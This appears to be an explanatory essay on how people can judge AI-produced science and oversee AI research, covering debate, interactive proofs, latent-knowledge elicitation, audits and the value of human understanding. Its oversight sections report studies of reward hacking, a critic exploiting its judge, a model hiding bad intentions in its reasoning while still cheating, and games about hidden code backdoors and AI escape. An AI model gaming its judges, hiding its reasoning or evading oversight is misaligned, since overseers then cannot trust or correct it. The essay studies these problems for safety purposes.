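In 1840 the English philosopher William Whewell gave the name *consilience* to a stronger kind of agreement, in which a theory built to explain one kind of fact also explains facts of a different kind. His favourite example was Newton's theory of gravity, which explained the motions of the moon and planets and then the slow change in the direction of the earth's axis.

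The best-known later case concerns atoms, whose existence some respected scientists still doubted in 1900. If atoms exist, two grams of hydrogen, for example, must contain a definite number of molecules, called Avogadro's number, *N*. In 1913 the French physicist Jean Perrin listed thirteen values for *N*, some his own and some other people's.

In one of his experiments, Perrin watched tiny grains of resin in water. Gravity pulls the grains down while water molecules knock them about, so they thin out with height, as air does on the way up a mountain. If their number halves over a height *h*, then

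*N* = *RT* ln 2/(*wh*)

where *w* is the weight of a grain in water (less than its weight in air, because it partly floats), *T* is the temperature, and *R* is a constant that physicists had measured in gases. At room temperature *RT* is about 2,400 joules. Grains that weighed about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons in water roughly halved in number every 0.03 millimetres, which makes *N* about 7 × 10²³.

Another method uses radium, which shoots out particles that become helium atoms. Physicists could count the particles, measure how much helium collected, and work out how many atoms the helium contained. Other methods used the blueness of the sky or the light of hot objects. All thirteen results lay between about 6 and 7.5 × 10²³ (the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³). If atoms did not exist, it would be very strange for resin grains and radium to give such similar numbers.

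The agreement was convincing because the methods were very unlikely to share a mistake. Anyone who followed both calculations could see that an error in the size of the resin grains would spoil Perrin's result but not the one from helium.

### Can outsiders tell that evidence is independent?

Suppose a machine's theory of flames contains a constant that nobody can interpret, and its output gives the value as 4.2 for each of thirteen different experiments. People can see that the experiments used different instruments, but not whether the machine worked out the constant afresh each time or adjusted each calculation towards the value it already had.

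People could partly test whether a machine's results come from the data. They could give each set of data to a separate copy of the machine that hadn't seen the other sets, or secretly alter the data and see whether the answer changed. If the machine reported the same number however they altered the data, the number didn't come from the data. But neither check would expose a false assumption that every copy shares, because the copies would apply it to altered and unaltered data alike.

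Astronomers face a version of this problem with Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Doboszewski and Elder consider the simulations of hot gas around it opaque. They argue that the main problem with some proposed machine-learning methods comes from these simulations, not from the opacity of machine learning. A network trained on the simulations can't independently check them, even if it works very differently.

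People can also easily mistake copies for separate opinions. At CASP in 2020, 12 of the 20 highest-ranking groups for Lupas's unsolved protein submitted the structure produced by one public server, some with small changes. Anyone who counted votes would have preferred that structure to AlphaFold's much better one. In that case the assessors could see the duplication because they could compare the structures atom by atom.

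### What a second test adds

The earlier calculation with 1,000 candidate theories shows how much independence is worth. The 10 true theories passed the first test along with 5 per cent of the false ones (49.5 on average), which gave each a 17 per cent chance of being true. Now give the survivors a second test that all true theories pass. If a share *q* of the remaining false theories also pass, a theory that has passed both tests is true with probability

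10/(10 + 49.5*q*)

| How the second test relates to the first | *q* | False theories left | Chance that a survivor is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 2.5 | 80% |
| Shares many of its weaknesses | 60% | 29.7 | 25% |
| Repeats it exactly | 100% | 49.5 | 17% |

If *q* stayed at 60 per cent, scientists would need six further tests to match one independent test. They would probably need more, because the false theories that survive each round are likely to be those best suited to passing the next.

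When people can't understand a theory, they may not know which row of the table applies to their tests. Two tests that look unrelated may both depend on the same hidden assumption. The safest course is to vary the instruments, the people, the software, the kind of phenomenon and as much else as possible, although testers can't deliberately vary an assumption they don't know about.

### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

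People might ask several AI systems to check a theory, but the systems' agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 language models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more errors, even if they came from different companies.

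Kim and colleagues measured this 60 per cent only on questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the *q* in the table, although the numbers happen to match. If a second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, it will agree with about 30 per cent of the first model's mistakes. That is still six times the 5 per cent in the first row.

Newer measurements mostly agree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4 per cent of them, but the vote did not always select that answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found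 correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 between different small models' errors on estimation questions, after reducing the influence of extreme values.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from different companies to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the usual formula for averages, three such models are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones. The correlation probably exaggerates how much bias the models share. Two forecasters who both give a coin a 50 per cent chance of heads will always err in the same direction, because neither can foresee the toss. But human forecasters have the same difficulty, and Spiro gives a typical correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 for them.

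*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement between models can identify correct reasoning better than models trained to grade each step. This method failed where all four models in the jury had learned the same convention. For example, they all linked a faint absorption line to a well-known signal from hydrogen, but the answer in the key was the cold gas between the stars. A new scientific theory is likely to break with some convention, so a jury of models trained on existing science may be least reliable for the theories people most need help testing.

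Experiments can expose errors that AI models share, because how a protein folds, for example, doesn't depend on what the models learned. But people still have to choose which experiments to run, since models with the same blind spot may all overlook the one that would reveal the error.

### Events too rare, too far away or too dangerous

Even a well-chosen test covers only the cases it includes. To be 95 per cent confident that a machine's theory leads to disaster no more than once in a million uses, people would need to use it about three million times without one. They could not wait long enough to build a record for a theory about something that happens once a century. Theories about the distant past are sometimes easier to test, because geologists can check predictions against rocks that nobody has examined, but the distant future has left no such evidence to check.

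A system may also be used in conditions outside the range in which it was tested. AlphaFold's record on proteins was little guide to how its successors would do on RNA, and a hurricane model trained on past weather may do worse in a warmer climate. It can help if the system estimates the accuracy of each answer. CASP has found that teams' own estimates of their accuracy on protein structures are consistently reliable, which lets biologists set aside doubtful structures. But those estimates need testing too, because a system that makes wrong predictions in new conditions may also misjudge their accuracy.

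Some claims are too dangerous to test directly. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion could start a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. The only direct test was to set one off. His colleagues calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it, and they exploded the first bomb in July 1945. They had checked one another's calculations and could say which assumptions the answer depended on. If the theory had been one that only a machine understood, they would have had only the machine's answer to examine.

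## How can people oversee AI research they cannot follow?

Teller's colleagues all knew the physics and had only one calculation to check, but the staff of an AI company may have to judge far more work than they can read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. Anthropic also estimated that by August 2026 its model Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised and approved the result. The definition doesn't require that person to understand the result. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts couldn't understand.

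Somebody still has to decide which results to accept, fund and deploy. Mistakes could do the most harm in research on whether AI systems are safe, because a wrong answer might lead a company to release a dangerous model. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods meant to let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves.

### Work with a test and work without one

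How hard it is to oversee AI research depends on the kind of research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people can evaluate it. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend.) In "number-go-up" work, people can look at a score. In normal science, they can use experiments and mathematics, even if no single number settles the question. In what he calls conceptual research, they can only think and argue. Einstein's relativity isn't conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

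Much alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that people can judge this kind of work when AI does it. He is more worried about questions such as whether an overall plan for controlling a much more capable model would work, since nobody can safely find out by trying it. He suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the methods for judging the rest.

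AI agents have since done well at some of the testable work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, which stands in for people supervising an AI that is more capable than they are. The score is

(trained student − teacher)/(student at full ability − teacher)

so 0 means the student does no better than its teacher and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and scored 0.23, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. But the gain vanished in production, as The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported. A follow-up in August 2026 held up better. Agents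 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, and Anthropic reports that their best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

People found out that the earlier result didn't carry over because they could measure it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that errors in conceptual work could go unnoticed even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Training an AI on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Some of the remaining mistakes may be unlike anything a human would do. For example, an agent might save a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. Ten papers might also each seem to show that the next model is safe while all relying on the same doubtful theory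 of how models behave.

Human scientists make similar mistakes. Physicists believed in the ether for most of the nineteenth century, but they could keep doing experiments until they discovered their error. Bowkis and colleagues worry that people could wrongly judge an AI system to be safe and release it, causing a catastrophe before anyone corrected the mistake.

### How a weak checker can verify a stronger one

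In some cases, people can verify a claim that they have no way of assessing directly. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks his friend whether he did. If the colours differ, the friend can answer correctly every time. If they don't, the friend has to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is

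1/2²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

After 20 correct answers, the man can be nearly certain that the balls differ, although he still can't see the difference.

In what computer scientists call an *interactive proof*, a prover tries to convince a verifier with limited abilities that a claim is true. The prover may be very powerful and may lie. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

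The method also works on more useful problems. Multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes a billion multiplications by the usual method. If a machine gives *C* as the answer, the verifier can pick a random list *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about three million multiplications. If even one number in *C* is wrong, the comparison exposes the error at least half the time, so after five checks, each with a new random list, the chance of missing it is at most 1 in 32.

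Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person could use this approach with a language model. The claim must be definitely true or false, and each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model answers. Their example is a conference schedule that should have no conflicts. If it breaks one of its 100 requirements, a random check finds the conflict 1 per cent of the time, and 20 such checks miss it about 82 per cent of the time. Checking the tables of numbers works better because the random list mixes all the entries together, so a single error is likely to show up.

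People also make mistakes when they check, so adding checks can make them more likely to reject a true claim. If the colour-blind man misremembers what he did in 2 per cent of rounds, and rejects the claim after one answer that seems wrong, he will reject a truthful friend's claim about a third of the time over 20 rounds.

Few scientific claims meet these conditions. Nobody knows the chance that a false theory of flames would fail the next experiment. A false theory can also be wrong in just one place, as when Newton's law of gravity failed visibly for Mercury but worked for nearly everything else. Physicists had no way to spread that error across all the law's predictions. The claim "this model is safe to release" is even harder to check, because people would first have to agree on what counts as safe.

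### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues proposed that when a claim is too complicated for a person to judge directly, two AI systems could argue for opposite answers and a human judge could decide who won. Each debater has a reason to find the weakest point in the other's case, so the argument should narrow until it reaches something the judge can check. In a demonstration, the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59 per cent of the time when the pixels were random and 89 per cent when two debaters chose them.

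*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate between AIs with the example of a large software change. One AI writes the code, and the other says that a function gives the wrong result. They argue about the function, then about one line in it, then about which version of a software library the company has installed. The judge can look up the version without reading the rest of the code.

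Jan Hendrik Kirchner and his colleagues tried a related approach in 2024, training a model to write solutions that are easy to check. A small model learned to tell correct solutions to mathematics problems from wrong ones, while a larger model practised writing both correct solutions and wrong ones that would fool the small model. Zhang and colleagues note that the correct solutions also became easier for people to check in a limited time. But the larger model's accuracy improved less than when the researchers trained it only to get the right answer.

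### What the recent experiments found

The largest recent test with human judges gives debate modest support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single copy argued for one of the statements, there was no real change in accuracy (51.3 to 48.8 per cent).

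The debate group started below 50 per cent, the score expected from coin tosses. Its percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If 92 people tossed coins, 53 or more would be right about 9 per cent of the time. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that debate can weaken a false belief than that it leads people to the truth. Groups did better when Carro and colleagues combined their members' answers by weighted voting, going from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

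AI judges had more varied results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of this variation. In its experiments, a strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether the solution was right and why, and a weaker model gave the verdict. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings, cutting the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument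 after the first critique made no measurable difference.

These experiments used debate to judge finished answers. Oversight matters at least as much in training, where a model can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes, a problem known as *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. More importantly, its accuracy stayed near that peak, whereas people who lacked the right answers could not tell when the model trained without a critic had begun to decline.

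The critic could also exploit the judge. When Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of its criticisms, it wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Limiting them to 150 words or fewer solved this but left the critic less room to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this kind of exploitation by default.

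### When the gap grows

A judge that can oversee a slightly stronger model may fail to oversee a much stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different abilities play four games that simulate oversight. They fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability, then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the stronger model were 400 points ahead on a rating of general ability. In chess, a player with a 400-point lead should score about 10 points in 11 games.

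| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | work out which player is the hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | find a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

These estimates already allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The chain works only if every step does, so five steps that each succeeded 90 per cent of the time would all succeed only 59 per cent of the time. The success rates fall further for stronger systems.

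The exact figures deserve limited weight because the games are simple and the models are now old, but the differences between the games are more informative. In debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters hardly did. In the game with hidden flaws in code, attackers gained more from extra ability than defenders did. How quickly people lose the ability to oversee AI research may therefore depend a good deal on its subject.

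Debate can also fail when the judge is good. A dishonest debater can break a simple question into so many difficult parts that the opponent knows there must be a mistake somewhere but can't find it. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it appeared in early experiments even though no one was trying to produce it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy in which one AI, Alice, breaks her claim into parts. Another, Bob, only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, not find the mistake. Alice then has to pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If she has hidden a mistake so well that she can't locate it either, she can't show that any of Bob's low estimates is wrong, and she loses.

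However, Alice can also lose with a correct argument if it is fragile. Suppose her claim is true only if 100 independent steps are all correct. If Bob gives each step a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, the claim has a 90 per cent chance of being true, but if he gives each step 99 per cent, the claim's chance falls to 37 per cent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee for honest arguments therefore covers only *stable* ones, whose conclusions don't change much when the estimates of their parts change slightly. Long mathematical proofs are fragile in this way, which is one reason to check them with a proof assistant instead. The first version of the article had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three of the article's authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

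Many scientific conclusions don't break into parts this neatly. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people judge a model's safety by weighing many uncertain results that share assumptions, and existing forms of debate have no good way to combine these results. A judge could therefore answer every small question correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

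People would have less need to judge an AI's arguments if they could get it to tell them what it knows. In 2021 the non-profit Alignment Research Center described why this is hard and called the problem *eliciting latent knowledge*.

In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of a camera. The people watching still see a diamond, but the AI's internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone. They want to train a "reporter", a program that reads the internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

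People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. One translates the AI's information into an answer, and the other predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the person would be mistaken, which is when people need a reporter.

Translation gets harder if the AI doesn't represent the vault in terms of diamonds. Some of the double-pendulum software's variables matched no familiar quantity, and a more capable system might describe a vault in equally unfamiliar terms. Someone would then have to decide which of its internal states count as the diamond being there, including in situations nobody had thought of when they learned the word "diamond".

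In 2022 Collin Burns and his colleagues looked for a pattern in a model's activity that gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation, since only one of the two can be true. Other researchers then showed that different patterns pass the same test, such as one that tracks what a character in the text believes. Another approach is to train a strong model with a weak teacher, in the hope that the student will learn the truth instead of the teacher's mistakes. The agents' score of 0.97 on that problem is encouraging, but the researchers could calculate it only because they had the right answers.

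Tools that turn a model's activity into text might help too. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes a newer one, the Jacobian lens, which identifies activity that makes the model more likely to say particular words later. It reveals what the model is in a position to say, which is only part of what the model represents. The article also warns that people monitor AI systems for things they can already name, such as deception or manipulation, so they could miss a dangerous pattern they have no name for.

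Carlsmith suggests gathering evidence on whether a model's honesty extends to problems harder than those it was trained on. If people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result to judge how much to trust it on level 3. He adds that this doesn't work if the model is deliberately manipulating the evidence. The method also assumes that the step from level 2 to 3 is like the step from 1 to 2, which is hardest to justify if level 3 requires concepts people don't have.

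### Readable output, explainers and audits

Institutions could also require that any AI results they use be in a form that people can read and check. Kirchner's experiment shows that models can learn to write this way, but pressure on what a model writes can also make its writing less informative. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues that Carlsmith mentions, a model trained not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning learned to hide them and kept cheating.

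Carter proposes building separate systems to explain discoveries, and new archives where people could question AI findings. Such systems could save scientists a great deal of time, but a clear explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations from a language model helped people check facts faster but also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. An explanation would be safer if it also included something people could test themselves.

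Bodkin and colleagues propose to examine the people instead. In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and question the team responsible, much like examiners at a thesis defence. Without using AI during the meeting, team members must show that together they thoroughly understand the design and how it works, and have a good grasp of the findings. If they fail, they must stop the work and hold back any release that depends on it until they can explain it. After repeated failures, the company loses permission to release that unit's work and must withdraw the affected releases.

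Nobody has yet shown that such audits make AI research safer. The audits Bodkin and colleagues describe wouldn't stop a company from using results that no one can explain, because the team doesn't have to know why a model behaves as it does if the rest of the industry doesn't know either. They are better suited to catching people who have stopped paying attention. They also need staff and auditors who know the field. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) warns that if an AI system can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, institutions may train fewer scientists and gradually lose the ability to evaluate what the AI produces.

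Other proposals would slow AI research directly. Bodkin and colleagues mention one that would limit the computing power used for research into more capable AI and require a delay before a new model may do AI research. The delay would give people time to study the model, but that won't help much if they have no good way to judge its work.

### What would the rules cost?

Carter opposes slowing down. He thinks breakthroughs may require some loss of legibility, because a system confined to concepts people already have can't replace those concepts. He also points to chess, where a person working with a computer could once beat either alone, but a human partner added nothing to AlphaZero. If science goes the same way, requiring a person to understand every step would hold it back more and more as AI improves.

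The safeguards in these experiments had drawbacks. Kirchner's model became easier to check but less accurate, and the word limit that stopped Kenton's critic from exploiting the judge also kept it from making more detailed points. In medicine, the drawbacks could be much more serious. A rule that doctors may prescribe only drugs whose workings scientists fully understand would have kept metformin from millions of people with diabetes.

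Metformin passed trials, however, and a proof assistant verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. When people have a good independent test, they have little reason to demand an explanation before they use a result, and a rule requiring explanations would sacrifice a lot for little extra safety. Carter's argument is weaker for results that have no such test. If an AI system argued, in terms nobody could follow, that its successor was safe to release, people who waited for an explanation might be delaying a real advance or avoiding a disaster, and they would have no reliable way to tell which.

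## What is lost if science advances without human understanding?

People who wait for an explanation before they use a result go without its benefits in the meantime, so whether they should wait depends on how valuable the explanation is. It may be valuable because people can use it, or simply because they want to know how the world works.

### What people can do with a theory they understand

In 1953 Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou used one of the first electronic computers to simulate a chain of masses joined by slightly irregular springs. They expected the energy to spread evenly along the chain and stay that way. Instead it spread out, came back and spread out again. The physicist Iulia Georgescu recounts in *Science Needs Scientists* that this result helped lead to chaos theory and to the discovery of solitons, waves that travel without changing shape. The computer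 supplied only numbers, which surprised the team because they already had an idea of how energy behaves. Someone without expectations would have had no reason to investigate further.

Jeannot adds that scientists who understand a theory can use it to guess at new hypotheses by analogy, connect it with other fields, tell when it no longer applies, and find its errors, as Bohr did with helium.

Understanding also matters to people affected by decisions based on a theory. Suppose a machine's theory of fish populations implies that a government should close a fishery for ten years. If people can follow the theory, a fisherman might object that it assumes cod stay in one bay, when he has caught cod there that were tagged in another. If nobody can follow it, he can only ask how often it has been right.

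Most of these benefits don't obviously require the understanding to be human. One reader of Georgescu's essay asked why another layer of AI tools couldn't apply the discoveries. Machines could also look for errors in one another's theories and carry ideas between fields, perhaps better than people do, since no person has read all of biology and all of physics. Shalyt and colleagues consider whether AI systems might develop mathematics that they can explain to each other but not to people, so that attempts at human understanding "might just slow down progress". They reply that physics would still need explicit theories that experiments can refute, and that people need explanations to direct the research. But machines could state and test explicit theories among themselves, so only the need to direct research is a reason for people to understand the theories.

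### Understanding as an aim in itself

The philosopher Alexander Bird holds that science progresses by accumulating knowledge. Finnur Dellsén holds that it progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world. A collection of correct results that no one can explain would be progress for Bird but only potential progress for Dellsén.

Many mathematicians seem to value understanding for its own sake. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, asked graduate students and postdocs what they liked most about mathematics. Understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty came ahead of solving problems, according to a Chinese report on the survey, DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). One respondent compared an AI-generated proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is solid,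 but the person who crosses has never touched the rock in the valley and doesn't know why the bridge had to be there.

Scientists' standards for understanding can change. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) recall in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* that two decades ago some astronomers dismissed work that relied heavily on computer simulations as not "real" theory. Astronomers now treat simulations as a legitimate part of their knowledge of galaxies, and some of the present discomfort with AI may fade in the same way. But Ting and his colleagues think understanding must be something people can pass on, so that others can rebuild it in their own minds.

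### The test of human understanding and direction

Hoda Heidari, a computer scientist, and Aydin Mohseni, a philosopher, try to turn these values into rules in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, so their case doesn't depend on the faults of present systems. In their view, one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding". People can divide this understanding among themselves, but each generation has to pass it on to the next. Scientists may therefore hand a task to AI only if it passes both parts of a test:

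- *Human understanding*: the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and it keeps the skills to do so in future.
- *Human direction*: accountable people still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes.

Whether AI can take over a research step depends on the field. AI can find and sort the papers for a review of a well-organised literature, because the understanding comes mainly from putting the findings together. It can't take an anthropologist's place in a village, because her relationship with the people there is the method. Heidari and Mohseni would check whether researchers can defend their work without AI, since nobody can see whether they consulted it privately. Claude suggested the wording of the test in their own article, and Heidari adopted it with minor changes.

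Two objections are that scientists have always depended on experts whose evidence they can't assess, as Hardwig described, and that they lose skills all the time. For example, few researchers could do by hand what their statistics software does. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when scientists gave up a task in the past, someone else, such as a toolmaker, usually kept the understanding it required, but AI can take over both the task and the checking without leaving anyone with that understanding. Ortmann argues that scientists need only good evidence that a system is reliable. Heidari and Mohseni reply that reliability may be enough for knowledge but not for understanding.

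Another objection is that AI systems could join the scientific community, which would make their understanding part of the community's. Heidari and Mohseni don't rule out AI members, but they say an AI member's understanding wouldn't help people explain, predict or contest anything unless people could acquire it too. They have already defined the aim as human understanding, which can make this reply look circular, but they also argue for that definition on the grounds that a society can't govern itself if it can't question the theories it acts on.

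Heidari and Mohseni make a similar point about research priorities, using an election as an example. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction wouldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from people deliberating and voting. This is a better argument for humans choosing the goals of research than for humans understanding the science. Voters can choose a goal, such as cheaper energy, without being able to explain the physics that engineers will use to reach it. Heidari and Mohseni also concede that the practical reason for human checks would be weaker if people could confirm that AI systems were reliable and shared their aims.

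### Seventy years of metformin

A drug can help a patient even if no one can explain how it works, and a family that leaves the coast before a hurricane is just as safe if the forecast came from an opaque neural network. If AI could find a cure years sooner without human understanding, holding it back until scientists understood it would mean that people died waiting.

Scientists have been trying for decades to explain how metformin works. The drug was approved in Europe and Canada in 1957, according to the review *Metformin*. *Controversial effects of metformin on human physiology and pathophysiology* reports that more than 150 million people now take it each year.

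Researchers have changed their minds several times about how metformin works. Before the 1990s they thought it lowered blood sugar mainly by making tissues such as the gut use more sugar. Later they thought it mainly stopped the liver from making sugar, and suggested it did so by blocking complex I, part of the machinery that cells use to release energy. But blocking complex I takes far more metformin than reaches the liver on a normal dose. Other studies found that in patients with early or well-controlled diabetes, the drug doesn't reduce the body's production of sugar.

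Sebo, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Metformin inhibits mitochondrial complex I in intestinal epithelium to promote glycaemic control*, studied the gut, where metformin is concentrated enough to block complex I. They bred mice whose gut cells made a yeast enzyme that does part of complex I's job and that metformin can't block. Metformin made the guts of ordinary mice take up more sugar, but it didn't have this effect in the altered mice. The experiments used male mice, so they don't settle how the drug works in people. Human data fit the explanation, however, because patients who take metformin have lower blood levels of citrulline, which the small intestine supplies.

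Doctors worked around metformin's effect on some cancer scans before anyone knew what caused it. These scans look for tissue that takes up a lot of sugar, and metformin can make the gut show up so strongly that it hides a tumour. By the early 2010s it was standard practice to stop the drug before such scans.

The same family of drugs also shows that not knowing how a drug works can lead to harm. In the 1960s doctors widely used phenformin and buformin, two stronger relatives of metformin. Both left the market in the late 1970s because they carried a higher risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The mechanism that Sebo and colleagues describe helps explain this risk, because cells with a blocked complex I turn more sugar into lactate. If doctors had known this in 1960, they might have looked for the problem sooner. The mechanism also connects metformin to berberine,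 a natural compound with a quite different structure that some people take for diabetes. In mice, berberine depends on the same effect in the gut.

Heidari and Mohseni's rules would have allowed metformin, because they let doctors use a treatment that has passed its trials. Scientists label such a finding as verified but not yet understood, and anyone who later relies on it in an argument has to say so. Funders pay people to explain these findings, starting with those whose failure would do the most harm. In an emergency, the research itself can go ahead without understanding if the stakes are exceptional, the public's representatives approve this democratically and openly, and scientists give priority to explaining the results afterwards.

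These rules prevent most of the harm to patients who could already benefit from a drug but, as Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge, not the harm to patients whose cure would have been funded by the money spent on explanations.

### Would people notice the loss?

People can lose understanding without realising it. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe three ways this could happen. A scientist has an *illusion of explanatory depth* if she thinks she understands a phenomenon better than she does, as she may when her AI model predicts it with 97 per cent accuracy. A field has an *illusion of exploratory breadth* if its scientists test only the hypotheses that suit AI tools but think they are testing all hypotheses. Scientists have an *illusion of objectivity* if they think a tool has no point of view, or represents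 everybody's, when it reflects its makers and its training data.

Psychologists had already found similar mistakes elsewhere. In one experiment, people who heard that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. People who look up explanations online tend to mistake access to information for their own knowledge, and students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew. None of these studies involved scientists using AI in their research, so the warning about science was a prediction.

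Later evidence supports parts of the claim that AI can create an illusion of understanding. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people learned to use a new programming library. Those who had AI help understood the concepts less well, were worse at finding errors, and saved no significant time. Heidari and Mohseni also cite Hao and colleagues, who found that AI use is associated with a narrower range of topics across science. These results show less understanding and less variety, but they don't show that people fail to notice the loss, which an illusion would require.

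Some people notice how using AI affects their own thinking. One young mathematician told Brandenberger and colleagues that having AI digest difficult arguments was "making me stupider". Another had missed obvious ideas because it is hard to look for a sixth idea when AI has suggested five. This resembles an illusion of exploratory breadth, except that this person realized they had missed something.

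### Will enough people want to understand?

Brandenberger and colleagues collected 268 survey responses between 17 September and 8 October 2026, about 85 per cent of them from graduate students and the rest from postdocs. Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. In *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, Romero (2026) reports that only about 9 per cent said it had risen, and sees this as a sign of a dying field.

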